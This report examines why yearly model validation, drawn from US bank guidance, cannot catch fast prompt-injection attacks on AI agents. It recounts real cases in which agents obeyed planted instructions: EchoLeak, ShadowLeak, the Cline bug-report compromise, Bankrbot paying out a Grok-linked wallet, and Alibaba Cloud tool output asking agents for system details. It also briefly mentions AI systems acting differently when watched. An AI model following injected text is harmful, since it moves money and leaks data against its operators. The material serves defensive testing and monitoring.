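# Monitoring deployed AI systems for attacks that periodic validation is too slow to catch

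## Periodic validation and prompt injection: the background

Runtime monitoring is the automatic checking of an AI system's inputs, actions or logs while the system is in use. Periodic validation is a scheduled, independent review of whether a model works as intended. Organisations usually validate a model before release and then every few months or once a year. The practice developed around statistical models, such as those banks use to estimate how many borrowers will default. Many organisations now also run agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task by calling tools such as email, a browser or a payment service. In an attack called prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions into text that an agent reads, to turn the agent against its operator or user. A hijacked agent can send a payment or leak a file within seconds, and an attack that begins the day after a yearly review may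 go unnoticed for most of a year.

### Where the yearly review comes from

US bank supervision is a well-documented case of periodic validation. Banks use models to decide on loans, value their holdings and work out how much capital they need, and a flaw in one model can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a bulletin called "Model Validation" in May 2000. The OCC (2011) replaced it with guidance, written jointly with the Federal Reserve, that kept validation at its core but also covered how banks develop, use and govern their models. Bankers mostly know this guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7.

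*Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a 2026 opinion piece in American Banker, attributes the change to the 2008 financial crisis. Before the crisis, banks relied on risk and valuation models that underestimated correlations under extreme market stress, and too few independent people challenged the results. In its 2011 cover letter, the Federal Reserve warned that banks could lose money by acting on incorrect models or misusing correct ones.

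The yearly cycle comes from one sentence of the 2011 guidance, which ContrarianAI's vendor page *OCC Bulletin 2011-12* reproduces. Banks should review each model "at least annually but more frequently if warranted" to determine whether it works as intended and whether the existing validation is sufficient. As worded, this yearly review need not include a new validation, because a reviewer could find last year's work still adequate. Many banks nevertheless built fixed validation cycles around the guidance.

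The 2011 guidance also called for ongoing monitoring. The law firm Orrick explains in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) that the guidance split validation into three components, which regulators have kept since. For a model that predicts loan defaults, validators check conceptual soundness by examining the design, the assumptions and the choice of data. For outcomes analysis, they compare predicted defaults with actual defaults. Ongoing monitoring means following the model between reviews to see whether it still performs as expected.

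The regulators intended that last component to be slower than runtime monitoring. In the current wording, from 2026, monitoring tracks the effect of changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance and market conditions. Market conditions can change in a day, but the list doesn't include deliberate attempts to fool the model. The output is a monitoring report, whose frequency depends on the kind of model, its importance and the arrival of new data. This is sensible for a model that predicts loan defaults, because a borrower may take months to miss enough payments to count as a default, and a daily check would have few outcomes to compare with the predictions.

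### The 2026 guidance and its gap

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2 and the OCC issued as Bulletin 2026-13. Under its section on validation, timing and frequency now depend on factors such as the model's purpose, its method and how often the bank changes it, with no fixed interval. Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start using a model earlier if it takes precautions, such as limiting what the model does or watching it more closely.

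The agencies also reduced the pressure to comply. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold that Orrick puts at $1 billion. A bank will not face supervisory criticism solely for departing from the guidance, but the agencies can still act against unsafe or unsound practices.

In October 2025, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2025) had already confirmed that community banks could choose how often to validate their models, in proportion to their risks. The OCC's position, which it repeated in a footnote to its *Model Risk Management* (2026), is that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation of community banks. On this reading, these banks needed no exemption because annual validation had never been required, and banks and examiners had applied the guidance more rigidly than intended.

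The banks have some reason to be cautious, however. American Banker cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label as guidance. A bank that expects an examiner to ask for last year's review will produce one regardless of SR 11-7's legal status.

The more important change for agents is that a footnote excludes generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) and agentic AI from the scope of SR 26-2, because the three agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". Other AI models remain covered. A bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything outside the scope. So a bank that runs a default model and an email agent has detailed official advice on validating the default model, but has to use its own judgement about how to control the agent.

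In the same bulletin, the OCC said that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. It is not clear that they have done so. On 4 November 2026, the OCC published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners. Following an executive order of that autumn, the framework uses "super intelligence" for the technologies that US law had until then called artificial intelligence. In AI research, the term usually means a system far beyond human ability.

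The framework mainly concerns generative and agentic systems, and it ranks risk by consequences more than by technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with internal drafts. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may adjust how often they validate a system based on how quickly it changes and its reliance on models that a vendor continuously updates. They may also monitor systems in real time for rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as for changes in average performance.

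This is much closer to what an agent needs than a yearly review is. But the key word is "may". Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable standards and no new expectations for banks. It gives examiners things to consider but doesn't specify how fast a monitor should react.

### An open question about cadence

Uncertainty about timing extends beyond banking. In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (report AI 800-4), in which Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) set out to record how organisations monitor AI after release and what stands in their way. They argue that tests before release are valuable but mostly take place in controlled settings that cannot reproduce real use. The same system may also respond differently to the same input on two occasions.

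The team began with 23 papers and a draft list of monitoring categories. It held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 experts from federal agencies, one for 26 outside experts, and one for 157 participants from industry, research and other fields. (These figures total 216, but the report elsewhere gives a total of over 250.) The team expanded its reading to 87 papers by following citations and participants' suggestions, with a cutoff of June 2025. Two reviewers sorted the participants' statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

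The result is a catalogue of gaps, barriers and open questions under six categories of monitoring. Periodic validation belongs mostly to functionality, which concerns whether a system continues to work as intended, while prompt injection falls under security, which covers attacks and misuse. The only barrier that Rao and colleagues list as specific to security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems themselves, such as acting differently when watched. This differs from prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in, for example, an email.

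When and how often to monitor a deployed system is an open question. In early 2025, participating practitioners asked whether monitoring should follow the calendar, particular events, or both, and how often a system should be re-evaluated. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The question of what should trigger a new evaluation came from the literature. The team did not test any interval against another. Setting a cadence may be difficult partly because "monitoring" in the report covers any kind of measurement after release, from field studies to incident tracking. No single cadence suits all of these, because a monthly report is soon enough to catch a gradual loss of accuracy but too late to stop an agent from following an instruction that makes it pay the wrong person.

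### How an agent works

A language model by itself turns text into more text. To make an agent, developers connect the model to software that can run tools, and the two then work in a cycle of reading, deciding and acting:

1. The software gives the model the operator's standing instructions, the user's task and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a request to use a tool, for example to open the newest message in a mailbox.
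3. The software runs the request and adds the tool output, meaning the text or data that comes back, to the text the model already has.
4. The model processes the longer text and produces its next request, or a final answer if the task is complete.

A turn of this cycle often takes only seconds, and a task may need dozens of turns. No human sees the individual steps unless the operator builds in a pause for approval.

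The weakness is in the third step, where the operator's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach the model as parts of one long text. A well-built accounting program, by contrast, stores whatever a supplier types in the "remarks" field as a remark and never runs it as a command. Developers of language models label the different parts and train the model to give more weight to the operator's words. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency, which can fail on an unusual input.

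### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that uses instructions to make an AI system act against its operator or user. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the system, as when a customer tries to get a shop's chatbot to break the shop's rules. In the indirect form, the attacker hides them in content that the system will read later, such as a web page, a calendar entry or an attachment. This attacker needs no account on the system and may never have contact with its user.

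As a harmless example of prompt injection, suppose someone asks an agent to summarise a web page with a recipe for lentil soup. The page's author has added a line asking any AI assistant to end its summary with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the injection has worked. Neither the user nor the operator asked for the word. The browser returned the page's text as tool output, and the model treated a sentence in it as an instruction instead of as part of the page.

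The faults a model validator usually looks for are absent here. The summary may be accurate and well written, and the model may be unchanged since it passed its last review. The harm in a serious case depends on what the agent can do. An agent that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, but one with access to a mailbox and a payment service can send documents to a stranger or money to the wrong account.

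### An invented example and four rates

A hypothetical company, with invented numbers, uses an agent to handle invoices. The agent reads emails, attached invoices and messages from suppliers' websites, compares them with the company's orders and prepares payments. It reads 100,000 items from outside the company every day, on average more than one a second, and 10 of them carry injected instructions.

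The base rate is the share of all items that are actual attacks, here 10 in 100,000, or 0.01%. Rates at real companies will be higher or lower, and a single company may see no attacks for weeks and then hundreds in a day.

If the company installs a detector, a classifier that scores each piece of text for signs of prompt injection, its detection rate is the share of attacks that it flags. A detector that flags 8 of the 10 attacks has a detection rate of 80% and a miss rate of 20%. Its false-positive rate is the share of *harmless* items that it flags. With 99,990 harmless items a day, even a 1% false-positive rate produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, compared with 8 correct ones.

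A detector's true positive and false positive rates do not depend on how common attacks are (the base rate), as long as the attacks and the harmless items stay of the same kind. However, the number of alarms and the share of them that are real depend heavily on the base rate. A developer who tests a detector on a collection in which half the items are attacks may therefore measure both rates correctly and still mislead a buyer about how many alarms to expect in daily use and what share of them will be real.

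The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. It can be lower or higher than the miss rate. Suppose the detector flags 8 of 10 malicious items, the company holds those back, and the agent obeys the instructions in only one of the 2 missed items. The miss rate is 20%, but the attack success rate is 10%. If the detector raises its flags only after the agent has acted, all 10 attacks may succeed even though the miss rate is still 20%.

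Researchers often compare attack success rates using AgentDojo, a public test bed in which agents carry out everyday tasks with simulated tools, such as email and banking. Some of the tool outputs contain injected instructions.

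## Why periodic validation misses attacks that take seconds

### The clock of an attack

A successful indirect prompt injection goes through six stages:

1. An attacker plants text where an agent may read it.
2. The agent reads the text.
3. The agent acts on it, for example by sending a file.
4. The damage occurs.
5. Someone notices.
6. The operator or the vendor fixes the weakness.

Planted text can sit for seconds or months before an agent reads it. According to *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, the attacker does not control when or whether the agent will read the text. Once the agent has read it, the damage may take only one or two tool calls. People have to notice and fix the problem, which took hours, weeks or months in the documented cases.

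EchoLeak shows how slow the last stage can be. It was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, that let an outsider extract a company's internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee did not have to click on anything, because the data left as soon as Copilot's answer appeared on the screen. Goldman (2025) reported in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* that the startup Aim Security found the flaw after about three months of reverse engineering Copilot.

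According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft, which began to fix the flaw in April, deployed a full fix on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June. Aim's cofounder, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that five months was very long for a flaw of this kind. Microsoft had needed time to involve the right teams and explain a new type of vulnerability to them, and in May it found more problems around the one it had tried to fix.

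The published accounts differ on how soon Copilot would have read the email. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning a user's mail in the background. Reddy and Gujral say it retrieves the email only when the user asks a question to which the email seems relevant. If they are right, an attacker could have planted the text weeks before it had any effect, and a search for suspicious activity on the day the email arrived would have found none.

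EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration. Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That paper also reports that Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 on a ten-point severity scale, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 on the same scale. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its type, but it was real-world only in the sense that Aim attacked a real product.

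A lack of known victims is also weaker evidence that an attack hasn't happened when the attack leaves few traces. In ShadowLeak, another demonstration that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* covers, researchers used an email to make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent send out data from a connected Gmail account. The attack worked every time in their controlled tests. The data left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's device logs might have contained no trace of it. A company that relied on those logs could have lost data without reaching the fifth stage.

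### Two attacks on real victims

Cline is an open-source coding tool. Its developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports filed on their public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent had permission to run commands on the machine where it worked. The dates below come from Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) and *Clinejection* (2026) by Adnan Khan, the security researcher who reported the flaw.

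| Date | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | 0 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 January 2026 | 11 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 8 January to 7 February | 18–48 | Khan tries three more times to reach Cline |
| 31 January to 3 February | 41–44 | Cline's nightly release process fails in ways that suggest tampering |
| 9 February | 50 | Khan publishes his findings; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes and starts replacing its credentials, but deletes the wrong token |
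| 10 February | 51 | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they have Cline credentials that still work |
| 11 February | 52 | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all the credentials and found no unauthorised release |
| 17 February, 3:26 am Pacific time | 58 | An intruder uses the surviving token to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | 58 | Cline publishes a clean version, and soon withdraws the altered one and revokes the token |

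The altered version was available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times, according to a blog post quoted in LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without asking the user. Cline calls this payload benign because OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source project and the intruder changed nothing else of substance. According to the blog post, though, OpenClaw has full access to the system it runs on. The intruder chose the payload, and Cline's users were lucky that it wasn't more harmful.

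The intruder probably got in by prompt injection. Khan called the agent the most obvious way in, but he couldn't confirm that whoever tampered with the release process had used it. He estimated that an attacker who filed one malicious report could prepare the tampering within minutes and then obtain the credentials at the next nightly release. The theft could therefore have taken less than a day, and the flaw stayed open for 50 days.

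Cline's audit of 11 February could not have revealed that the stolen token still worked, because it compared the company's published releases with its source code. The audit correctly found no unauthorised release, as the intruder did not publish one until six days later.

The theft from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot, was much faster. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that a post on the social network X on 4 May 2026 induced Grok to write out a payment instruction in public. Bankrbot, an agent that makes cryptocurrency payments, treated Grok's reply as a command and sent the attacker 3 billion tokens, worth between $155,000 and $200,000. Bankr, the company behind the bot, attributed the transfer to prompt injection in a statement quoted in BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

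The recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon afterwards, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026). A Bankr developer later said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the company would discuss the rest with the token's community. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) still classes the harm as realised. Because no effective limit stopped the bot from making the payment, recovering the funds depended on persuading people afterwards.

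Bankr had once had a defence against this attack. An earlier version of its agent ignored all replies from Grok, precisely to stop one AI system from passing injected instructions to another. The developers did not carry that block over when they rewrote the agent, as CryptoSlate reports. A reviewer who examined the earlier version could have approved it for good reason, and the approval would have told nobody anything about its replacement. (This is the main argument for testing at every change.)

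Public demonstrations of attacks can appear faster than most organisations review their systems. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counted four, from different research teams, in about ten days of July 2026. Such demonstrations prove that an attack is possible, but showing that criminals use it requires evidence from outside the laboratory. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

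Google searched for prompt injections in an archive of the public web with two to three billion pages in each monthly snapshot. Most of the suspicious text came from articles and papers about prompt injection. Among the injections meant to influence AI systems, many were pranks, attempts to promote a business, or requests that AI systems leave the site alone. The few meant to steal data or delete files were mostly crude, and some looked like experiments by the website's owner. But the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

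The archive leaves out most social media, where the attack on Grok took place. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on web pages, also notes that Google did not estimate how common they are on the public web. An organisation therefore has to measure its own base rate because it cannot take one from this research.

### How long a review takes to find a lasting fault

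Periodic validation works best on faults that stay in place until someone finds them, such as the excessive permissions of Cline's agent. To calculate the average delay before a review finds such a fault, suppose that an organisation reviews a system every T days, the fault appears at a random point between two reviews, and each review has the same probability p of finding it.

The next review is on average T/2 days away. If every review finds the fault with probability p, independently of the others, the organisation needs 1/p reviews on average. The first comes after T/2 days and each further one adds T days, so the mean delay is

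T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

If reviews happen every 90 days and always find the fault (p = 1), the mean delay is 45 days. If each review has only a 50% chance of finding it, the mean delay is 135 days. With yearly reviews, these delays rise to about 183 and 548 days.

These figures are probably too optimistic, because reviews are rarely independent. A team that missed a fault because it had no test for it will probably miss it again with the same tests. Suppose that half of all faults are easy to find (p = 0.9) and half are hard (p = 0.1). The average p is still 0.5, but the mean delay with a 90-day cycle is 455 days instead of 135. Hard faults account for nearly all of that delay, since they last 855 days on average.

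The first signs of tampering at Cline appeared 41 days after the company added the agent. If Cline had reviewed its systems every 90 days, on dates unrelated to the agent's launch, the chance of a review within those 41 days would have been 46%. With yearly reviews it would have been 11%. Treating these figures as the chances of preventing the tampering assumes that the reviewer would have recognised the problem and that Cline would have fixed it the same day. Khan found and reported the flaw in time, but Cline took 39 days to act on his report. The formula covers only the time until someone finds a fault, so the time taken to fix it has to be added.

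Catching a short attack depends on someone looking while it happens. A 90-day cycle has 129,600 minutes, so if a reviewer looks at the live system at one random moment in each cycle, the chance of seeing a 60-second attack in progress is about 1 in 130,000.

Looking more often helps little. One look a week raises the chance of catching a one-minute attack in progress to about 1 in 10,000, and one look a day raises it to 1 in 1,440. To catch half of these attacks, a reviewer would have to look every two minutes, day and night, which would in effect be a slow form of runtime monitoring rather than periodic validation.

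An attack may leave traces that outlast it, so a reviewer who reads three months of stored logs could find a theft that took one minute, if the system recorded the right events. Such reviews are worth doing, but on a 90-day cycle they would detect an attack 45 days late on average, even if the reviewer never missed anything. The thief in the Grok case needed far less time than that to sell the tokens.

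### Susceptibility and occurrence

The calculation of 1 in 130,000 favors periodic validation because it assumes that the reviewer looks at the live system. Most security tests of a model measure susceptibility without using live traffic. Susceptibility is how likely the system is to obey an injected instruction if one arrives. Measuring occurrence, meaning whether one has arrived, requires checking the emails, web pages and other tool outputs that the deployed agent reads.

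*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical susceptibility test. The security company Gray Swan collected 85 trajectories, which are records of the steps agents took in real coding and personal-assistant tasks. For each one, it chose a place where an outsider could plausibly have inserted text of any length, and a goal that an attacker might have. Shade, an AI system Gray Swan had trained to write attacks, wrote the inserted text. The testers then replayed the trajectory on the new model from that point and counted the attack as successful if the model carried out the attacker's goal.

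This sensible design can reveal before release that a model is easy to hijack, but it has limits, some of which the report acknowledges. A model may behave unexpectedly when continuing a trajectory that another model began. Gray Swan had trained Shade against Anthropic's Claude models, so comparisons between companies' models need caution. Every goal had to be achievable in a single turn, which excludes attacks that build up over several steps. Even without these limits, the test could not have detected a real attacker, because none was involved.

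The agent at the invented invoice company from the previous section reads 10 malicious items a day. Suppose it obeys 2% of them and the company has no other defences. Over 90 days it reads 900 malicious items and obeys 18. At the end of the quarter, a validator runs 1,000 prepared attacks that are as difficult as the real ones, and about 20 succeed. The validator correctly reports an attack success rate of 2%, but the report includes none of the 18 attacks that cost the company money.

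If the company validates every day instead, it will have 90 estimates of about 2% but still no record of the 18 attacks. The extra tests would quickly reveal a change that raised the rate from 2% to 20%. But however many prepared cases the company runs, it won't learn from them which supplier's invoice contained an injected instruction on Tuesday, or which payment it should try to stop.

Prepared cases can also become outdated without any change to the agent. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) describes an incident from the first days of December 2026. A developer was using an AI agent to run the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a large Chinese cloud provider. After about an hour of normal use, some requests began to return text that told the agent to send back details of his computer, his project and the agent's operating instructions.

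The developer sent nothing, and there is no evidence that any other agent did. Alibaba Cloud said the text was a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and promised to stop sending such prompts. Alibaba Cloud is a well-known vendor, and the developer's checks suggested that the responses came from its servers. The text appeared only when a request included the official tool's exact identifier, and another user could not reproduce it. A validator who had tested the tool that morning, or with slightly different software, would probably have seen ordinary output and approved it.

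### What a clean test proves

Even as a measure of susceptibility, a test in which no attack succeeds is weaker evidence than it seems. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, for most individual and team subscribers. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks the agent's actions. Before making the change, Anthropic commissioned an evaluation from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, and it published the results in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

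Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios with indirect prompt injections and ran each one ten times. Anthropic did not see the scenarios in advance. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm in real use, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. With auto mode on, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5.

The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 5.83% of attempts when OpenAI's own automatic review was on, and in 19.03% when the agent had full access without it. Because the attacks can work, the clean result for the Claude models is evidence that those models resist them.

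To see how much evidence, suppose that each attempt has a true probability q of success and that all attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no success in n attempts is (1 − q)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large.

For n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. If the true rate were higher, Trajectory Labs would have had a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

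But the 720 attempts cover only 72 scenarios, each run ten times. The ten runs use the same task and the same trap and differ mainly through randomness in the model's output, so a model that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. If all ten runs always turned out alike, the evaluation would contain only 72 independent observations, and the bound would rise to about 4%. The appropriate figure lies somewhere between 0.4% and 4%, and the published results do not allow a more precise answer.

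For the invoice company, with its 10 malicious items a day, a success rate of 0.4% would mean one successful attack about every 24 days, and a rate of 4% would mean one every two or three days. The true rate may be far below both.

The evaluation also provides little evidence of how much auto mode contributed, because the models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it. With permission checks switched off and no additional safeguards, only 0.09% of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded on average. If this average covers the same three models and 720 attempts on each, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with 0 in 2,160 with auto mode, a difference that could easily be chance.

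Both bounds also assume that future attacks will be drawn at random from the same collection as the 72 scenarios. Real attackers don't choose at random, and an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the defence responds and needs only one approach that works. Results on a fixed set of attacks, however many there are, can't give an upper bound for an adaptive attacker.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks in this evaluation against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those it reported on. This made the test fair, since every model faced unfamiliar attacks, but it may also have made the test easier. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), which analyses a large public competition, found that attacks developed against the most robust models often worked on others, with success rates of 44% to 81%, while attacks developed against vulnerable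 models rarely worked on more robust ones. If Opus 4.7 is less robust than its successors, attacks developed against it would probably fail against them, even if new attacks designed for the successors would succeed.

The competition also gives an idea of what people can do when they are free to adapt. Its 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts and succeeded in 8,648, with at least one success against each of the 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. To count, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and conceal it. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which someone who sends a malicious email to a stranger usually cannot. But a rate per attempt understates the danger from a persistent attacker. At 0.5% per attempt, someone who makes 200 attempts will succeed once on average.

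On 26 August 2026, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a working attack on Opus 5 in auto mode. The versions that Trajectory Labs tested were dated almost six weeks earlier, and the 72 scenarios did not include this kind of attack. Crosley (2026), in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, points out that Rehberger's report does not contradict the earlier result, and that Rehberger warned that his samples were small. Anthropic closed the report without treating it as a vulnerability. According to Rehberger, the company said that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee.

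That position is reasonable, but it is more modest than what a reader might infer from a headline figure of zero. Anthropic stated some of the limits in its announcement. For example, the evaluation left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions, and Anthropic warned in a footnote that OpenAI had updated its automatic review a week earlier, which could change the results. The OpenAI half of the comparison was therefore already out of date when it was published.

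### What validation is good for

Model validators can fairly say that validation was never meant to detect attacks, and the 2011 banking guidance called for ongoing monitoring alongside the scheduled review. Relying on the review alone is therefore hard to defend when an organisation gives an agent access to its email and payments, but it is easy to do when the review is the only control with a fixed date and a signed report.

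Validation is good at finding excessive permissions because they are visible without an attack. Cline concluded that giving an AI system command access while it reads text from strangers is equivalent to giving every GitHub user that access. A reviewer could have concluded the same from the agent's configuration on the day Cline added it. Cline has since removed the agent and says that any similar automation in future will have read-only access.

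ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026) summarises a larger example from Bedrock AgentCore, Amazon's platform for business agents. Researchers at the security company Zenity showed that they could take over one publicly accessible agent and from there reach every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region. One main cause was a default role that allowed each agent to read, change and delete the others. Someone can find such a fault in an afternoon by reading the list of permissions, and removing it limits the damage from every later injection, including those that no detector recognises.

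Reviews can also find weak designs. According to CryptoSlate, Bankr's documentation already described controls such as a read-only mode and a list of approved recipients. A reviewer could have asked why an account with access to $150,000 or more did not use them, and why a public post by another AI system counted as permission to pay. Gruss told Goldman that the basic flaw in EchoLeak was the mixing of trusted and untrusted data, which is part of the design and does not change from day to day.

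Finally, validation finds systematic faults, which appear every time someone repeats the same steps. Cline's failure to revoke its token was one such fault. Staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the token the intruder held. Cline now requires staff to test whether an old credential has stopped working. A scheduled exercise in replacing credentials might have exposed the problem before anyone depended on the result.

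EchoLeak is probably the best argument for slow, careful review. Aim's researchers spent three months on a single product and found a serious flaw, which was fixed before anyone exploited it, as far as Microsoft knows, so no monitor had to detect an attack. But an organisation cannot count on a fix arriving before an attack. In Cline's case, a researcher's warning came in time but did not help.

A validator can also test the monitoring itself. For example, the validator can place a harmless instruction in a mailbox that the live agent reads, without telling the security staff, and measure how long it takes for someone to respond. This measures the detection delay of the whole organisation, including the people who read the alert. If nobody has responded by the end of the day, the validator has found a lasting fault, which is the kind a scheduled review can find.

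## Adversarial tests in the release pipeline

A release pipeline automatically builds, tests and ships each change to a software system. Developers have long used pipelines to check that a change hasn't broken an existing feature. If they add simulated prompt injections, they can also find a new weakness before the change reaches users. When Bankr's developers rewrote their agent, they lost its block on Grok's replies. A stored test that simulates a Grok reply requesting a payment would probably have failed on the first run, revealing that the block was missing.

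Like a validator's tests, these tests measure susceptibility, so they can't detect a real attack. But they may shorten the time a lasting fault stays open from months to hours.

### A test run, step by step

Suppose a developer at the hypothetical invoice company proposes letting the agent read a new source, the chat messages that suppliers send to the accounts department. The proposal starts a test run, as would a new model version, a rewritten instruction, or an extra tool or permission. Langfuse's *LLM regression testing*, a vendor's guide to ordinary quality checks, also recommends a test run for every change to a prompt, a model or the component that fetches documents. The company should also run the tests every night, even if its own developers have changed nothing, and whenever it learns of a new attack on a similar agent.

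The pipeline then starts a copy of the agent in a closed environment. The copy reads a mailbox of invented emails, and its payment service records each request without moving any money. The copy's permissions must match the live agent's, because an agent that cannot pay anyone will pass every payment test.

Next, the pipeline inserts attacks into the emails, invoices and chat messages. Some come from a stored collection of attacks that have worked before, including any the company has caught in live traffic. Others are new, usually written by another language model, because an agent whose developer has spent months fixing failures on the stored attacks will do well on those in particular. The pipeline runs each attack several times, since the same agent may obey an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next.

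The pipeline scores each run by what the agent did. If the payment log shows a transfer to the attacker's account, the attack succeeded, even if the agent wrote that it would ignore the suspicious message. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses two yes-or-no checks: whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, and whether it completed the user's. The second check is necessary because an agent that refuses all work has an attack success rate of zero. In one of the paper's experiments, training against injections cut the share of ordinary tasks that a small model completed from 40% to 15%.

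Finally, the pipeline compares the results with those of the last release and allows or blocks the change. In the set-up Langfuse describes, a new version must score above a threshold and get approval from someone with authority. An example configuration from Promptfoo, a widely used testing tool, is stricter because a single failed test stops the build.

### Who owns the tools

Promptfoo is an open-source tool that can test for over 50 types of vulnerability, including direct and indirect prompt injection, according to the online profile *Promptfoo*. The profile distinguishes it from two other open-source tools. Promptfoo reruns one set of tests on each new model or prompt, Microsoft's PyRIT coordinates attacks, and NVIDIA's garak is a library of ready-made probes.

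OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo, subject to the usual closing conditions. It said that over 25% of Fortune 500 companies trusted Promptfoo's tools. It also said that it would build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents, and that the open-source project would continue.

This matters because companies use such tools to choose between suppliers. Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security* shows how to run the same tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in parallel. Under the deal, one of those three would own the tool that compares them. Open-source code offers real protection because anyone can inspect it for bias. But any supplier can train its models on public tests, whoever owns them, so a careful buyer would keep some attacks private.

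### How many attempts a decision needs

Suppose the old version of the invoice agent obeys 1% of injected instructions and the new version obeys 2%. The company's losses would double, but a small test would probably not reveal it. For two versions with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of independent attempts needed on each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

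The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, so the test will wrongly report a difference between two equally vulnerable versions 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the test will detect a true difference of this size 80% of the time. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. Larger differences need far fewer attempts. Distinguishing 1% from 5% takes about 280 per version, and distinguishing 1% from 10% takes about 100.

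The attempts have to be independent, and repeated runs of one scenario are not. VentureBeat reports, from an Anthropic system card of February 2026, that a single attempt without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time and that the rate of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If all the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that rate. Some scenarios must therefore have been much harder than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed.

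A standard correction for this divides the total number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. If the invoice company runs 230 scenarios ten times each and ρ is 0.5, its 2,300 attempts count as only about 420 independent ones. It would learn more about the overall rate from 2,300 different scenarios. Repeats are still useful for finding attacks that work only occasionally. If an attack succeeds one time in ten, a single run will miss it 90% of the time and ten runs will miss it 35% of the time.

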